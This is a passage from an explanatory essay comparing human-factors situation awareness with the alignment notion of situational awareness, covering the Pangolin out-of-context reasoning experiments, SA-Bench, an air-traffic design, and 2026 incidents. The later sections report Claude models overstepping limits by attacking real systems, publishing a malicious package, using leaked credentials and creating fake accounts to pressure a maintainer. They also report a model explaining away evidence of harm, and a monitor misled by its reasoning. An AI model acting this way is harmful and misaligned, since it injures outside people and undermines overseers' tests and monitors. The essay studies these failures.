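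The model might also learn such patterns from many examples without needing the paper. It may also be simpler for a model with a detailed picture of the world to include itself in that picture, even if this does not improve its predictions. Berglund and colleagues present all of this as speculation to encourage research.

### The experiment with seven chatbots

In "Taken out of context" (2023), Berglund and colleagues tested an ability that they thought situational awareness would require, rather than situational awareness itself, because they did not think that the base models of the time knew that they were language models. These models had been through pretraining but no further training as assistants. They called the ability out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts learned in training when the prompt neither contains those facts nor clearly points to them. For example, a model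 would be doing this if it passed a safety test because it had read a paper about the test during training.

The team invented seven chatbots, each with its own habit. One, Pangolin, answers in German. They fine-tuned existing models on descriptions of the chatbots, then asked the models, for example, how Pangolin would reply to an English question about the weather. The prompt did not mention German, and the training data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. To succeed, the model had to act on a description it had seen only in training.

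The experiment failed at first. The team trained the largest version of GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each description, and it gave the right kind of answer at most 6 percent of the time. Without this training, the model scored 2 percent, and the team attributed the difference to noise in the scoring.

They then replaced the copies with 300 different paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Accuracy rose to 17 percent. It rose further when they added examples of three other invented chatbots following their own descriptions, but these examples did not help without the paraphrases. With both, the four GPT-3 models, from smallest to largest, scored 10, 14, 29 and 37 percent on the team's standard prompt.

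Accuracy differs greatly between the tasks in these averages. The table gives the accuracy of the smallest and largest GPT-3 models on that prompt, rounded to the nearest 10 percent.

| Chatbot | What the description says it does | Smallest GPT-3 | Largest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always replies that it is helpful, harmless and honest | 60% | 100% |
| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | 0% | 70% |
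| Aardvark | Gives a country's international calling code | 0% | 60% |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a message | 0% | 10% |
| Narwhal | Says whether a text is positive or negative | 10% | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

Quokka's task only requires the model to repeat a fixed phrase. Without that task, the averages for the four sizes are roughly 2, 2, 18 and 25 percent. The improvement with size is therefore real, but it comes mostly from two tasks. The largest model never answered in German on this prompt, although German is the team's main example.

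Part of the larger models' advantage had little to do with out-of-context reasoning, since they were better at the tasks even when the prompt stated them outright. Even the smallest models could learn to recite the descriptions, but larger models were better at acting on them. In GPT-3, Cotra had noticed the same gap between being able to state a fact and using it.

In a harder version, the prompt referred to each chatbot indirectly, for example as the assistant made by a fictitious company called Latent. The model had to connect two facts from separate documents, that Latent makes Pangolin and that Pangolin speaks German. The best average score was only 9 percent. But with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 answered in German most of the time, which is hard to explain unless it had combined the two facts.

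#### A description that changes what training finds

The team also tested whether such facts could affect later training. They rewarded LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, for writing positive film reviews as Pangolin. A review could earn up to 1 point for being positive and another 10 for being in German, a bonus that was not mentioned in the prompt.

One group of models was fine-tuned on data that included the descriptions of Pangolin, and a control group on the same data without them. The control group learned to write more positive reviews but never found the bonus, and its average reward levelled off at 0.94. After 500 steps of training, the models trained on the descriptions answered in German 88 percent of the time and had an average reward of 9.16.

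This experiment is the closest to the worry about safety testing, because information the model had only read led it to a loophole it would otherwise have missed. The case is still artificial, since the researchers chose a reward that matched the description and the model did not need to understand that anyone was rewarding it. Training needed only an occasional German reply, prompted by the description, to reinforce.

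#### Why this is only a building block

None of these experiments required a model to know anything about itself. The model had to work out how Pangolin would answer, much as the amnesiac could correctly describe what Brad Pitt should do about his illness. A model could get every question right without knowing that it was a language model or that it was being tested. Berglund and colleagues accept this and say that even scores near 100 percent would not show a dangerous form of situational awareness.

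"Taken out of context" studies out-of-context reasoning, a smaller ability than situational awareness, to help forecast when situational awareness will appear. The forecast required an ability that researchers could already measure in weak models and that improved gradually with model size. This approach works only if situational awareness really requires out-of-context reasoning, which the paper calls plausible.

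That requirement is clearest for a model that must act without writing down its reasoning. A model that reasons in writing could first recall the paper about a test and then apply it step by step. The team excluded this case because people monitoring the model could read its reasoning and intervene. A model could also find the relevant paper in its prompt and not have to recall anything. Their experiments therefore apply mainly to models that exploit a test from memory, without writing out their reasoning. Researchers have since tested much more capable models by asking them directly about themselves and their circumstances.

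## Engineers who apply the three levels to machines

Engineers who build monitoring and decision-support systems use Endsley's theory as a specification for software, whereas alignment researchers adopted the phrase without the theory. The engineers treat perception, comprehension and projection as tasks a system has to do, which a machine can do whether or not it experiences anything. This usage is now common. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts 2,860 studies into fields and allows that an individual with situation awareness may be a person or a machine. In one of those fields, "system autonomy", the agents are robots and drones.

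### Data fusion and its matching levels

The idea has a precedent in data fusion, which combines data from several sources to estimate the state of something. A computer does this when it merges reports from two radars into a single track for one aircraft. In the second half of the 1980s, a group working for the US Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL) developed a model for military systems that sorts such work into levels. According to *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025), the model has become the de facto standard.

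Later revisions added level 0 and reworded the others. The table applies the revised levels to the two airliners flying towards each other at 35,000 feet.

| JDL level | What the system estimates | In the example | Nearest level in Endsley's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Patterns in the raw signal | Which radar echoes come from aircraft | None |
| 1 | Individual objects | Each flight's position, speed and identity | 1, perception |
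| 2 | Relations among objects | The flights are converging at the same altitude | 2, comprehension |
| 3 | Outcomes and what they would cost | They will lose separation in 2 minutes 20 seconds | 3, projection |
| 4 | The system's own performance | One radar is out of alignment | None |

*Reference Model of Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks for Predictive Situation Awareness* (Park and Laskey, 2018) credits a 2001 paper by Lambert with noticing that JDL levels 1 to 3 resemble Endsley's. Park and Laskey add that her model describes perception, comprehension and projection but gives no procedure for carrying them out, while the JDL model is somewhat more specific.

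The JDL levels match Endsley's only approximately, because JDL levels differ in what the system estimates, while Endsley's differ in what a person does with the information. For example, tracking software predicts where a single aircraft will be at the next radar sweep. This prediction is level 1 in the JDL scheme because it concerns one object, but level 3 in Endsley's because it is a forecast.

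The model's developers regard it as an invention rather than a discovery about minds. Alan Steinberg and four colleagues, several of whom worked on its revisions, wrote "We made it up" in a 2023 history of the model for ISIF Perspectives On Information Fusion, a magazine for fusion engineers. They judge such models by whether they separate problems that need different solutions. They see no fundamental reason why machines can't do the higher levels of fusion, and they note that a machine learning system may infer a situation directly from sensor measurements, without first identifying the objects in it.

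Endsley gave a keynote subtitled "Creating systems that understand situations" at this community's 2011 conference in Chicago, according to her company, SA Technologies.

### How a program comprehends

Level 2, comprehension, was the hard part to build. Salerno, Hinman and colleagues reviewed the field for the US Air Force in *Information Fusion for Situational Awareness* (2003) and found that most users of the JDL model had concentrated on detecting and tracking objects. They based their own design on Endsley's levels, although they described her model as one of human awareness. For Level 2, their system would compare incoming reports with stored patterns of past activity, such as the preparations for an attack. Because attacks are rare, the system would have few examples to learn from, and they warned that it could produce many false alarms and misses.

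The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) reviewed programs that imitate soldiers and pilots in military simulations. Early programs used simple rules of the form "if these events occur, then the situation is S". They performed poorly because they reasoned only from events to situations, ignored uncertainty and had no memory of earlier events.

Belief networks, which link situations to events by probabilities, deal with the first two problems. They rely on Bayes' theorem:

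Pr(S | E) = Pr(E | S) × Pr(S) / Pr(E)

Here S is a situation, E is an event, and Pr(S | E) is the probability of the situation once the event has occurred. Suppose 10 percent of flights one afternoon are about to steer around a storm. Of those, 80 percent turn off their route in the next minute, compared with 2 percent of other flights. The program detects a turn, which is perception. It then raises the probability that the flight is avoiding the storm from 10 percent to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.018), or about 82 percent, which is comprehension.

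The program can then predict what the flight will do next. If 90 percent of storm-avoiding flights stay off their route for at least four minutes, and 20 percent of other turning flights do, the probability that this flight will do so is about 77 percent. The program uses this projection to decide what to look for next. Researchers built networks of this kind for air combat and monitoring nuclear power plants.

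The clearest definition of machine awareness comes from work on an older design, the blackboard system, in which separate programs post sensor readings, interpretations and forecasts to a shared store. The National Research Council wrote that whatever is posted at a given moment "constitutes the agent's awareness of the situation". By that standard, a programmer can print out a machine's awareness and read it. *Cognitive Aspects of Higher Level Fusion* (Lambert and Trentelman, 2016) later described software that comprehends and projects in this functional sense and discusses the result with a military commander.

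### Scoring language models on the three levels

Each of these programs needed experts to supply its rules, patterns or probabilities. A language model already has a great deal of general knowledge, so researchers wanted to know how well it could perform without that help. Tang, Chu and colleagues (2024) built a test called SA-Bench on Endsley's levels in *Towards Benchmarking Situational Awareness of Large Language Models*, although they credit the definition to Fracker.

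The test has 1,966 multiple-choice questions. About half concern warships and cover perception and comprehension. For these, the model reads technical data and works out, for instance, how well a ship could defend itself or what two ships could do together. For the rest, the model reads news articles and forecasts a time, place, route, threat or alliance.

Tang and colleagues tested nine models. The best was a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the scores below are old and provide little evidence about current models.

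| Questions | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ships (levels 1 and 2) | 71.9 | 88.7 |
| News forecasts (level 3) | 62.5 | 82.1 |
| All | 67.5 | 85.6 |

GPT-4o did well on questions about what a single ship could do and badly on those about ships acting together, where it averaged about 39, compared with 74 for people. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its overall score slightly. Tang and colleagues sorted 100 of the models' errors and attributed 26 to "over-reasoning". In one, the model had to work out how many targets a ship could hit. The expected answer was the number of missiles aboard, but the model allowed for some missiles failing to hit their targets, which seems more realistic.

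A bigger weakness is that a model can score well on the forecasting half by agreeing with the annotators, whatever happened later. Three groups of volunteers chose the correct answers from the articles. The majority answer usually stood, and experts decided when all three groups disagreed. One worked example describes a merchant ship attacked at 5 a.m. that needs about five hours of repairs. The expected answer, that it will sail at 10 a.m., requires only reading the passage and adding five hours. The test also scores levels 1 and 2 together, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether a model missed a fact or misunderstood it, a distinction that Endsley's taxonomy of errors depends on.

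*WGSR-Bench* (2025), a later test based on a wargame, includes tasks in which a model has to recognise terrain and forces, then the relations between them, and then assess the whole situation, including threats and control of key points. Perception now has its own tasks, but projection has none. The three steps are closer to the JDL's objects, relations and threats than to Endsley's levels.

### Ten requirements for "artificial situation awareness"

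In both tests, the model receives information that someone else has already gathered. A controller's assistant would have to gather it continuously, so *Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026) specifies a whole system. Hildebrandt, who works at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, argues that an AI system can support an operator's awareness only if it maintains "something functionally analogous" to awareness. He calls this artificial situation awareness and adds that the term does not imply that the system experiences anything.

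His premise is debatable as a general claim, because a radar screen supports a controller very well without comprehending anything. The premise is more plausible for a system that gives advice, because bad advice can mislead a controller who would have managed without it.

Hildebrandt lists ten requirements and takes the first three from Endsley's levels. Others come from the distributed account of awareness, from research on how much to automate, and from work on making autonomous systems understandable to their users. He adds a lasting history and a record of reasoning because a computer has to be given both explicitly. The table gives his ratings for a language model on its own and for one with document retrieval, in which software looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt.

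| Requirement | What the system must do | Model alone | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real-time perception | Take in live data continuously | No | No |
| 2. Structured comprehension | Combine the data into a coherent picture | Minimal | Partial |
| 3. Projection | Model what will happen and when | Minimal | No |
| 4. Temporal depth | Keep a history, from seconds to weeks | No | Partial |
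| 5. Transparency | Let operators inspect its internal state | No | Partial |
| 6. Operator state modelling | Estimate the operator's workload, attention, awareness and trust | No | No |
| 7. Auditability | Record how each output followed from the data | No | Partial |
| 8. Governed activation | Follow explicit rules on when to inform, advise or act | No | No |
| 9. Inter-agent coherence | Detect and settle disagreements among its parts | No | No |
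| 10. Self-monitoring | Check its own reliability and limits | No | No |

A model on its own fails the first requirement because it has no connection to the traffic, and the fourth because it keeps no memory between conversations. Hildebrandt calls this "expertise without experience": the model may have learned the separation rules thoroughly and still have no information about where any aircraft is.

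He rates a third design as capable in principle of meeting all ten. In it, several agents, some of them language models with tools and some ordinary programs, share a knowledge graph, which is a database of things and the relations between them. One part of the graph holds the rules of air traffic control, and only experts can change it. The other part holds the current traffic, and the agents update it as events happen, recording a time and a name with every change.

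#### The storm and the two aircraft

Hildebrandt illustrates the design with a simulated control centre. Aircraft A turns left of its course to avoid bad weather. A monitoring agent detects the turn, and the system runs a fixed series of checks on the weather, the pilot's intention, possible conflicts and likely future paths. The projection agent runs continuously and has already put A and a second aircraft, B, on a watchlist because their paths were converging.

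The conflict detector looks up the required separation and finds that controllers resolved similar cases in this sector by telling an aircraft to descend. At this stage, one agent may predict a conflict in four minutes while another predicts that the paths will separate without intervention. A supervisor agent has to reconcile these predictions before anything reaches the controller.

Another component then decides how strongly to intervene. It can inform, recommend, recommend urgently, or prepare an action that the controller can accept in one step. Here, four or five minutes remain, the agents agree, and the controller is moderately busy, so the system recommends urgently and shows the options. The system never acts alone, because the controller is legally responsible for keeping the aircraft apart.

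#### How much the assessment establishes

The ratings are Hildebrandt's judgements about what each design could do in principle. He ran no experiment, and he describes the requirements as "proposed rather than validated", with a prototype still to come. Two of the ratings look inconsistent, because he rates a retrieval system lower on projection than a language model alone, even though the retrieval system contains a language model and should project at least as well.

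The third design also passes largely because he gave it a component for each requirement. Adding a supervisor nominally meets the requirement that a system detect disagreements among its agents, but it doesn't show that the supervisor would catch a real disagreement. Hildebrandt points out that agents built on the same language model are likely to make the same mistakes. If two agents each miss one conflict in 20 and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in 400, but if they always miss the same conflicts, the second agent won't catch any that the first missed.

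He considers self-monitoring the hardest requirement. To check whether a system that reports 90 percent confidence is right 90 percent of the time, engineers have to know the correct answers, which they do in a simulator but often not in operation. He thinks the attempt is worthwhile because operators in accidents often failed to notice that their own awareness was declining. Each additional check also takes time, and advice that arrives after the aircraft have passed is useless, so he suggests a faster, less thorough mode for urgent cases.

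The table is still useful as a checklist. It shows that a model with a good SA-Bench score would meet only some of a control room's needs, and that much of the rest depends on what engineers build around the model.

### Machines that people have to understand

Half of Hildebrandt's list is needed only because people have to work with the system. According to research on human–AI teams, a person who oversees a machine needs situation awareness of the machine as well as of the job. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports wide agreement that AI systems must be transparent enough for people to interact with them and oversee them effectively.

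Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* divides what the person needs to know into three parts. Taskwork awareness concerns the job, such as where the aircraft are. Agent awareness concerns the AI system, including what it is doing and how reliable it is at the moment. Teamwork awareness concerns how the two are sharing the work. A controller may understand the traffic very well and still be surprised by aircraft B because she thought the software was monitoring it.

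She also separates transparency, which shows what the system is doing and is about to do, from explanation, which mostly covers what it has already done. An account of why the software recommended a descent may improve the controller's mental model of the software for future use, but it won't help much with a conflict four minutes away.

Jessie Chen and colleagues had already used the three levels to specify what an autonomous system should show its user. As Hildebrandt summarises their model, the system should communicate what it perceives, its reasoning, and its projections and planned actions. In the storm example, a display might show that A has turned left, that the software attributes the turn to the weather, and that it predicts a conflict with B in four minutes. If the pilot has just told the controller that he turned because of a sick passenger, the controller can see which step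 is wrong and discount what follows from it.

*Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) predicts that people and machines will increasingly need shared awareness as AI systems become more capable. But more information from the machine won't always help. Hildebrandt cites research suggesting that when a system's diagnoses fall below a certain accuracy, the harm from people's tendency to defer to it can outweigh the benefit of its advice.

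In all this work, being "situation-aware" is a design goal, and the situation is the task environment: traffic, ships, weather, or the operator's workload. The machine needs information about itself only when it affects the task, such as a failed sensor or an unreliable forecast. Hildebrandt's system could meet all ten requirements without containing the information that parts of it are language models. He designed it for a simulator, and none of the requirements involves distinguishing simulated aircraft from real ones. Alignment researchers regard that ability as a possible hazard, but meeting all ten requirements would not show whether the system has it.

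## Which human-factors assumptions carry over to language models

Endsley's theory describes a person doing a job, so it assumes several things that are nearly always true of people at work. Only some of these assumptions hold for language models.

| Assumption about the operator | What becomes of it in the alignment sense |
|---|---|
| The situation lies outside the person who knows it | Dropped: the model is part of what it has to know about |
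| An assigned goal settles what is relevant | Reversed: the model's goal is what assessors doubt |
| The situation changes during the task | Kept for long tasks, but hardly matters for a single question |
| Attention and working memory are the main limits | Dropped, though other limits take their place |
| One lasting agent holds the awareness | Strained: one network runs many separate conversations |
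| Awareness is separate from the decision | Kept in some definitions and dropped in others |
| More awareness is better | Reversed if the model's goals are bad |

### The model as part of its own situation

An air traffic controller's situation consists of aircraft, weather and the time left before something happens. She may also need to notice that she is tired, but researchers don't test whether she knows she is a controller. With language models, alignment researchers are mostly interested in facts about the model itself, such as who trained it, what its trainers reward, and whether anyone is testing it now.

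The closest aviation parallel to a language model that knows it is being tested is a pilot taking a check flight in a simulator. He knows that the aircraft isn't real and that an examiner is watching. On Endsley's account, this knowledge hardly matters because it doesn't help him fly, but an alignment researcher might consider it the most important thing he knows. Airlines can accept that pilots know when they are being tested because pilots have strong reasons to fly just as carefully on real flights, including wanting to stay alive, but assessors can't assume that a model has any such reason to behave the same way outside the test.

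Another assumption in human factors is that a person's job determines what they need to know, but a language model may have goals outside its job. The assistant told to delete server logs needs to know whether the sender has the authority to order this, whether a backup exists, and whether anyone still needs the logs. It doesn't need to know whether an assessor invented the company, because a good assistant would give the same answer either way. But knowing this would be useful to a model with another goal, such as avoiding retraining.

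Alignment researchers decide what to ask a model about by considering what it could exploit if it had the wrong goal. According to *Taken out of context*, the risk arises when a model is misaligned and its overseers underestimate its awareness. Endsley counts only what the job requires as situation awareness, so much of what these researchers call situational awareness would not qualify.

### Time, memory and copies

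A language model's situation stays the same while it answers a single question, but changes during a long task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models worked with software tools for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a stretch. Each tool result gave the model new information, so it had to keep updating its picture of the situation, much as an air traffic controller does.

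A model also gets information of different ages. Its prompt can contain information that is seconds old, but its training data stops at a fixed date. Much of the training text about language models describes earlier ones, so a model's picture of itself may be outdated even when its information about the task is current.

Human limits on attention do not carry over directly to language models. An air traffic controller can't look at two corners of the screen at once, whereas a language model can draw on its whole prompt for each piece of text it produces. But a model doesn't always act on what is in its prompt. Anthropic replayed parts of one long run by Claude Mythos 5 and inserted a reminder of which systems the model was allowed to touch. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when three of its own turns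 followed the reminder. A person who did this would seem to have forgotten the reminder, but the model still had the full text in its prompt.

Long-term memory, which helps experienced controllers get around such limits, was itself the bottleneck for the models in the Pangolin experiment.

The distinction between a mental model and a situation model fits language models better. The network's fixed weights hold general knowledge, like a mental model, and its processing of a particular conversation represents the current situation, like a situation model. But a controller has one of each, while a network can run thousands of conversations at once, none with access to the others, so "the model knows it is being tested" may be true in one conversation and false in another at the same time.

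It is also less clear what "itself" refers to for a language model. Being tested is a fact about the current conversation, but training changes the weights that all the model's conversations share. A model could therefore be right about whether it is being tested and wrong about whether training will change it, or the reverse.

### Knowing and acting

Endsley separates awareness from the decision that follows it. Alignment researchers do so less consistently. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes evaluation awareness as models "recognising when they are being evaluated, and altering their behaviour as a result". By this wording, a model that recognises every test but behaves no differently has no evaluation awareness.

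Including altered behaviour in the definition of "evaluation awareness" makes sense for an assessor, since only the change in behaviour spoils the test. But under that definition, saying that a model behaved differently because of its evaluation awareness is circular, in the way that Flach warned about. Endsley's separation of awareness from behaviour is worth keeping for this reason.

### The three levels applied to a possible test

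Endsley's terms can describe the assistant with the server logs. At level 1, it registers the cues in the prompt: the company's name is unfamiliar, the logs happen to record misconduct by the administrator who wants them deleted, and the request arrives just after the assistant has read them.

At level 2, the assistant works out what these cues mean together and concludes that this is probably a test, because real administrators rarely hand an assistant the evidence against them and then ask it to destroy that evidence, but people who write safety tests often invent such scenes.

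At level 3, it forecasts what will follow from each answer:

| | It deletes the logs | It refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The request is a test | Assessors record a failure, and the developer may retrain the model | The model passes |
| The request is real | Evidence of misconduct is lost | The administrator complains or finds another way |

The scheme works well up to this point. It distinguishes between a model that misses the cues that it is being tested, one that notices them but doesn't infer that it is in a test, and one that knows it is in a test but doesn't know what failing would lead to. The difference matters to assessors because they can remove a cue from a prompt, such as an odd company name, but can't easily remove what a model has learned about how people write tests.

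Endsley's three levels work less well for knowledge that comes from training. Endsley's air traffic controller also relies on things learned earlier, such as the separation rule, but uses them to interpret aircraft that are on the screen now. A language model's knowledge of some elements of its situation comes from training. Its prompt may contain nothing about who developed it or what that developer tests for, so it has no information about these to perceive at level 1. *Taken out of context* points out that developers reward models for accurate statements about themselves during fine-tuning, though not during pretraining. It suggests that awareness acquired in fine-tuning may be easier to control, and so less dangerous.

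Endsley's three levels do not include self-knowledge. They didn't need to for pilots, who don't mistake themselves for somebody else, but a language model could complete all three without it. Suppose the model receives the same exchange as a transcript and is asked to comment on what "the assistant" should do. It could spot the cues, infer that somebody is testing the assistant, and predict that a failure would lead to retraining, all without knowing that it is the assistant. Adding a fourth level would not solve the problem, because self-knowledge matters at every level: the model has to know that the cues are in its own prompt, that it is the one being tested, and that it would be the one retrained.

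The levels also leave out the model's goal. One model might refuse to delete the logs because they are evidence, and another because somebody may be watching. Both could have the same perception, comprehension and projection, and so get the same score on a test of the three levels, but assessors mainly want to know which goal a model has.

### Whether "awareness" implies experience

In people, perceiving and understanding usually come with conscious experience, and Smith and Hancock made consciousness part of their definition. Ngo and colleagues ruled out this reading for language models. *Taken out of context* calls situational awareness "a form of self-awareness", but explains this as a model connecting its knowledge to its own predictions and actions.

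These disclaimers let researchers treat behaviour as evidence of situational awareness without first settling whether a model feels anything. But they can't control how other people read the word "awareness", just as a careful definition of "situation awareness" couldn't control how prosecutors used the term.

The word also implies that a single belief lies behind a model's various answers, an assumption the disclaimers do not address. In its first report on its cybersecurity incidents, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic suggested that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Its investigators asked "What does it mean for a model to hold a belief?" and reported that they sometimes disagreed about the answer.

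One of their experiments shows the difficulty. They paused Mythos 5 during the run and asked whether it might be causing real harm. It acknowledged the possibility in 13 percent of its answers, but in 27 percent when they described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. If a pilot's answers changed like this, most people would say that he knew about the danger and was reluctant to admit it. They would be assuming that his belief stayed the same and only his willingness to report it changed.

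A model may have no settled belief about its situation. *Taken out of context* formally defines a model as knowing something only if its answer holds however the question is worded. By that definition, Mythos 5 spent much of the run without settled knowledge of whether its surroundings were real. This would be a problem even if the model had no experiences.

### The incidents Anthropic described in September 2026

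Anthropic examined four incidents, all in cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. In each, a Claude model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve secret information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they attacked systems belonging to real organisations. None of the prompts listed the systems that were part of the exercise.

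In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

Most of the evidence available to the model suggested that the system was real. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to a separate copy of the same model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly treated the result as evidence of a real system after only 1 percent of its actions. It described the result as part of the simulation after 72 percent and did not discuss the question after the other 27 percent.

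The comparison is not quite fair, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the subject itself. But the original also gave increasingly poor answers when asked. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88 percent of its answers. The figure was near 15 percent about 170 actions later, and close to zero by the time the model published the package.

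#### Read as a failure of situation awareness

In human-factors terms, this looks at first like a level 2 failure, because the model had the facts but misread what they meant. Jones's controllers did the same when they explained away cues that contradicted a false picture. In both cases, someone had supplied the false picture at the start, deliberately in Jones's experiment and by mistake in Anthropic's tests.

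The separate copies also give an unusually good estimate of what Billings called attainable awareness. An accident investigator can only guess what a perfectly alert crew would have made of the instruments, but Anthropic could show the same evidence to the same model without the preceding hours of work. The copies did much better, so the evidence was not simply too obscure for the model.

Endsley's taxonomy of errors includes relying too much on default values. A nurse makes this error by preparing a syringe at the usual strength when the prescription calls for a different one. The same error may partly explain why language models mistake real situations for simulations. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards that conclusion whenever they are uncertain.

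Mythos 5's error may be less innocent than that of Jones's controllers, however. They gained nothing from their false picture, whereas Mythos 5's allowed it to carry on with its task. When it admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing anyway. In 56 percent of these cases it withdrew the admission and said that its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its activity in only 7 percent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, but when challenged it called that a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent. Even a 5 percent chance should have been enough to make it stop.

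Anthropic also checked the model's activations for doubts that its written reasoning did not express. The model explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these, one of Anthropic's tools translated an internal signal as "this is real". The tool can produce false readings of this kind, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

#### Better awareness did not always change the decision

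Anthropic then edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, and let the model continue from there. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the edits raised from about 11 percent to 88 percent the share of runs in which it said the target might be real. It went ahead in about 45 percent of runs with or without the edits. Endsley separates awareness from decision-making, and by that distinction the edits improved only the model's awareness.

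A definite statement that the system was on the public internet had much more effect. The model then never published the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. It seems to have treated any uncertainty about whether the system was on the public internet as permission to continue.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, knew that it had reached a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it, from 69 percent of replays to 67 percent. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 percent, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. For Endsley, permission would be one of the things the model needed to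 know to do its job. The model's error would therefore be about permission rather than whether the company was real, and making it more certain that the company was real would have been the wrong remedy.

The third model that Anthropic studied closely, an internal research model, did test whether the internet it could reach was genuine, but wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy. Much later it recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs. It always stopped when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the systems were real, and never when Anthropic wrote that they were simulated. These edits show that stopping depended strongly on what the model concluded about the systems, but not how easily it would reach the right conclusion by itself.

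The distributed account draws attention to how the model's false picture of the situation passed to the system that was supposed to check it, which a study of the model alone would miss. Anthropic later ran one of its AI monitors over the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

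#### Read as situational awareness

In the alignment sense of situational awareness, Mythos 5 did rather well on one central point, recognising its stage of development. It correctly said that it was in an evaluation, applied this knowledge to itself, and used it in choosing what to do. But it wrongly inferred that an evaluation could not affect anybody outside.

The usual contrast between evaluation and deployment encourages this inference because it combines whether somebody is assessing the model with whether its actions have real effects. Assessors try to keep tests harmless, so a model under assessment usually has no real effects, but in these incidents it did. A model can therefore have high situational awareness, by a definition that covers only whether it is being evaluated or deployed, and still have very poor situation awareness in the human-factors sense.

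### Whether more awareness is the danger

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes alignment researchers' usual worry using Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recognised tests much more often than earlier models did. This made it harder to tell whether the model was aligned or only behaving well for the test. Mythos 5 did roughly the reverse, mistaking real systems for a test and treating that as a reason to behave worse.

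For such a model, more awareness seems protective. Anthropic's July report, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, described the behaviour the company most wanted to see as "recognizing that a target is real and stopping without being prompted". An airline could describe what it wants from its pilots in much the same way. In the replays, an unmistakable sign that the systems were real stopped both Mythos 5's original plan and the research model's attacks.

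A second case gives less reason for confidence. In July 2026, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers could not yet say when the model had understood that its actions were real.

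*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) later recreated the test in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. If a model can state that people would be hurt and still attack, a more accurate picture of its surroundings will not be enough to stop it.

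Whether more awareness is good or bad depends on what the model would do with it. Being able to recognise real people and real systems will make a model safer if it is disposed to avoid harm, but more dangerous if it has a hidden goal, because it can also recognise when to hide that goal. Developers can't easily provide the benefit without the risk, because training a model to tell real systems from simulated ones more accurately will also make it better at spotting simulated tests.

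Developers could instead try to make good behaviour depend less on the answer, by training models to hold back when they are unsure. Anthropic has training tasks in which a legitimate obstacle stops the model from finishing, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure. Anthropic left early versions of some of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training and now considers that a mistake. In simulated scenarios, an AI grader scored models for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. A version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

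Newer models behave better in such scenarios. Anthropic recreated the incidents in simulation and found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had said that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. These figures could overstate how often the newer models would harm real systems, or understate it if the models behaved well in other runs because they suspected an assessment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being evaluated.

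Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that assessors count harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has said that it is in a simulation. This is sensible, because Mythos 5's reasons for saying so were often invalid, but some models will then fail the assessment for doing in a simulation what they would never do outside one. The real incidents don't have this problem, but the four that Anthropic described in September amount to only seven runs, by four different models on different tasks.

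## How situation awareness is measured in people

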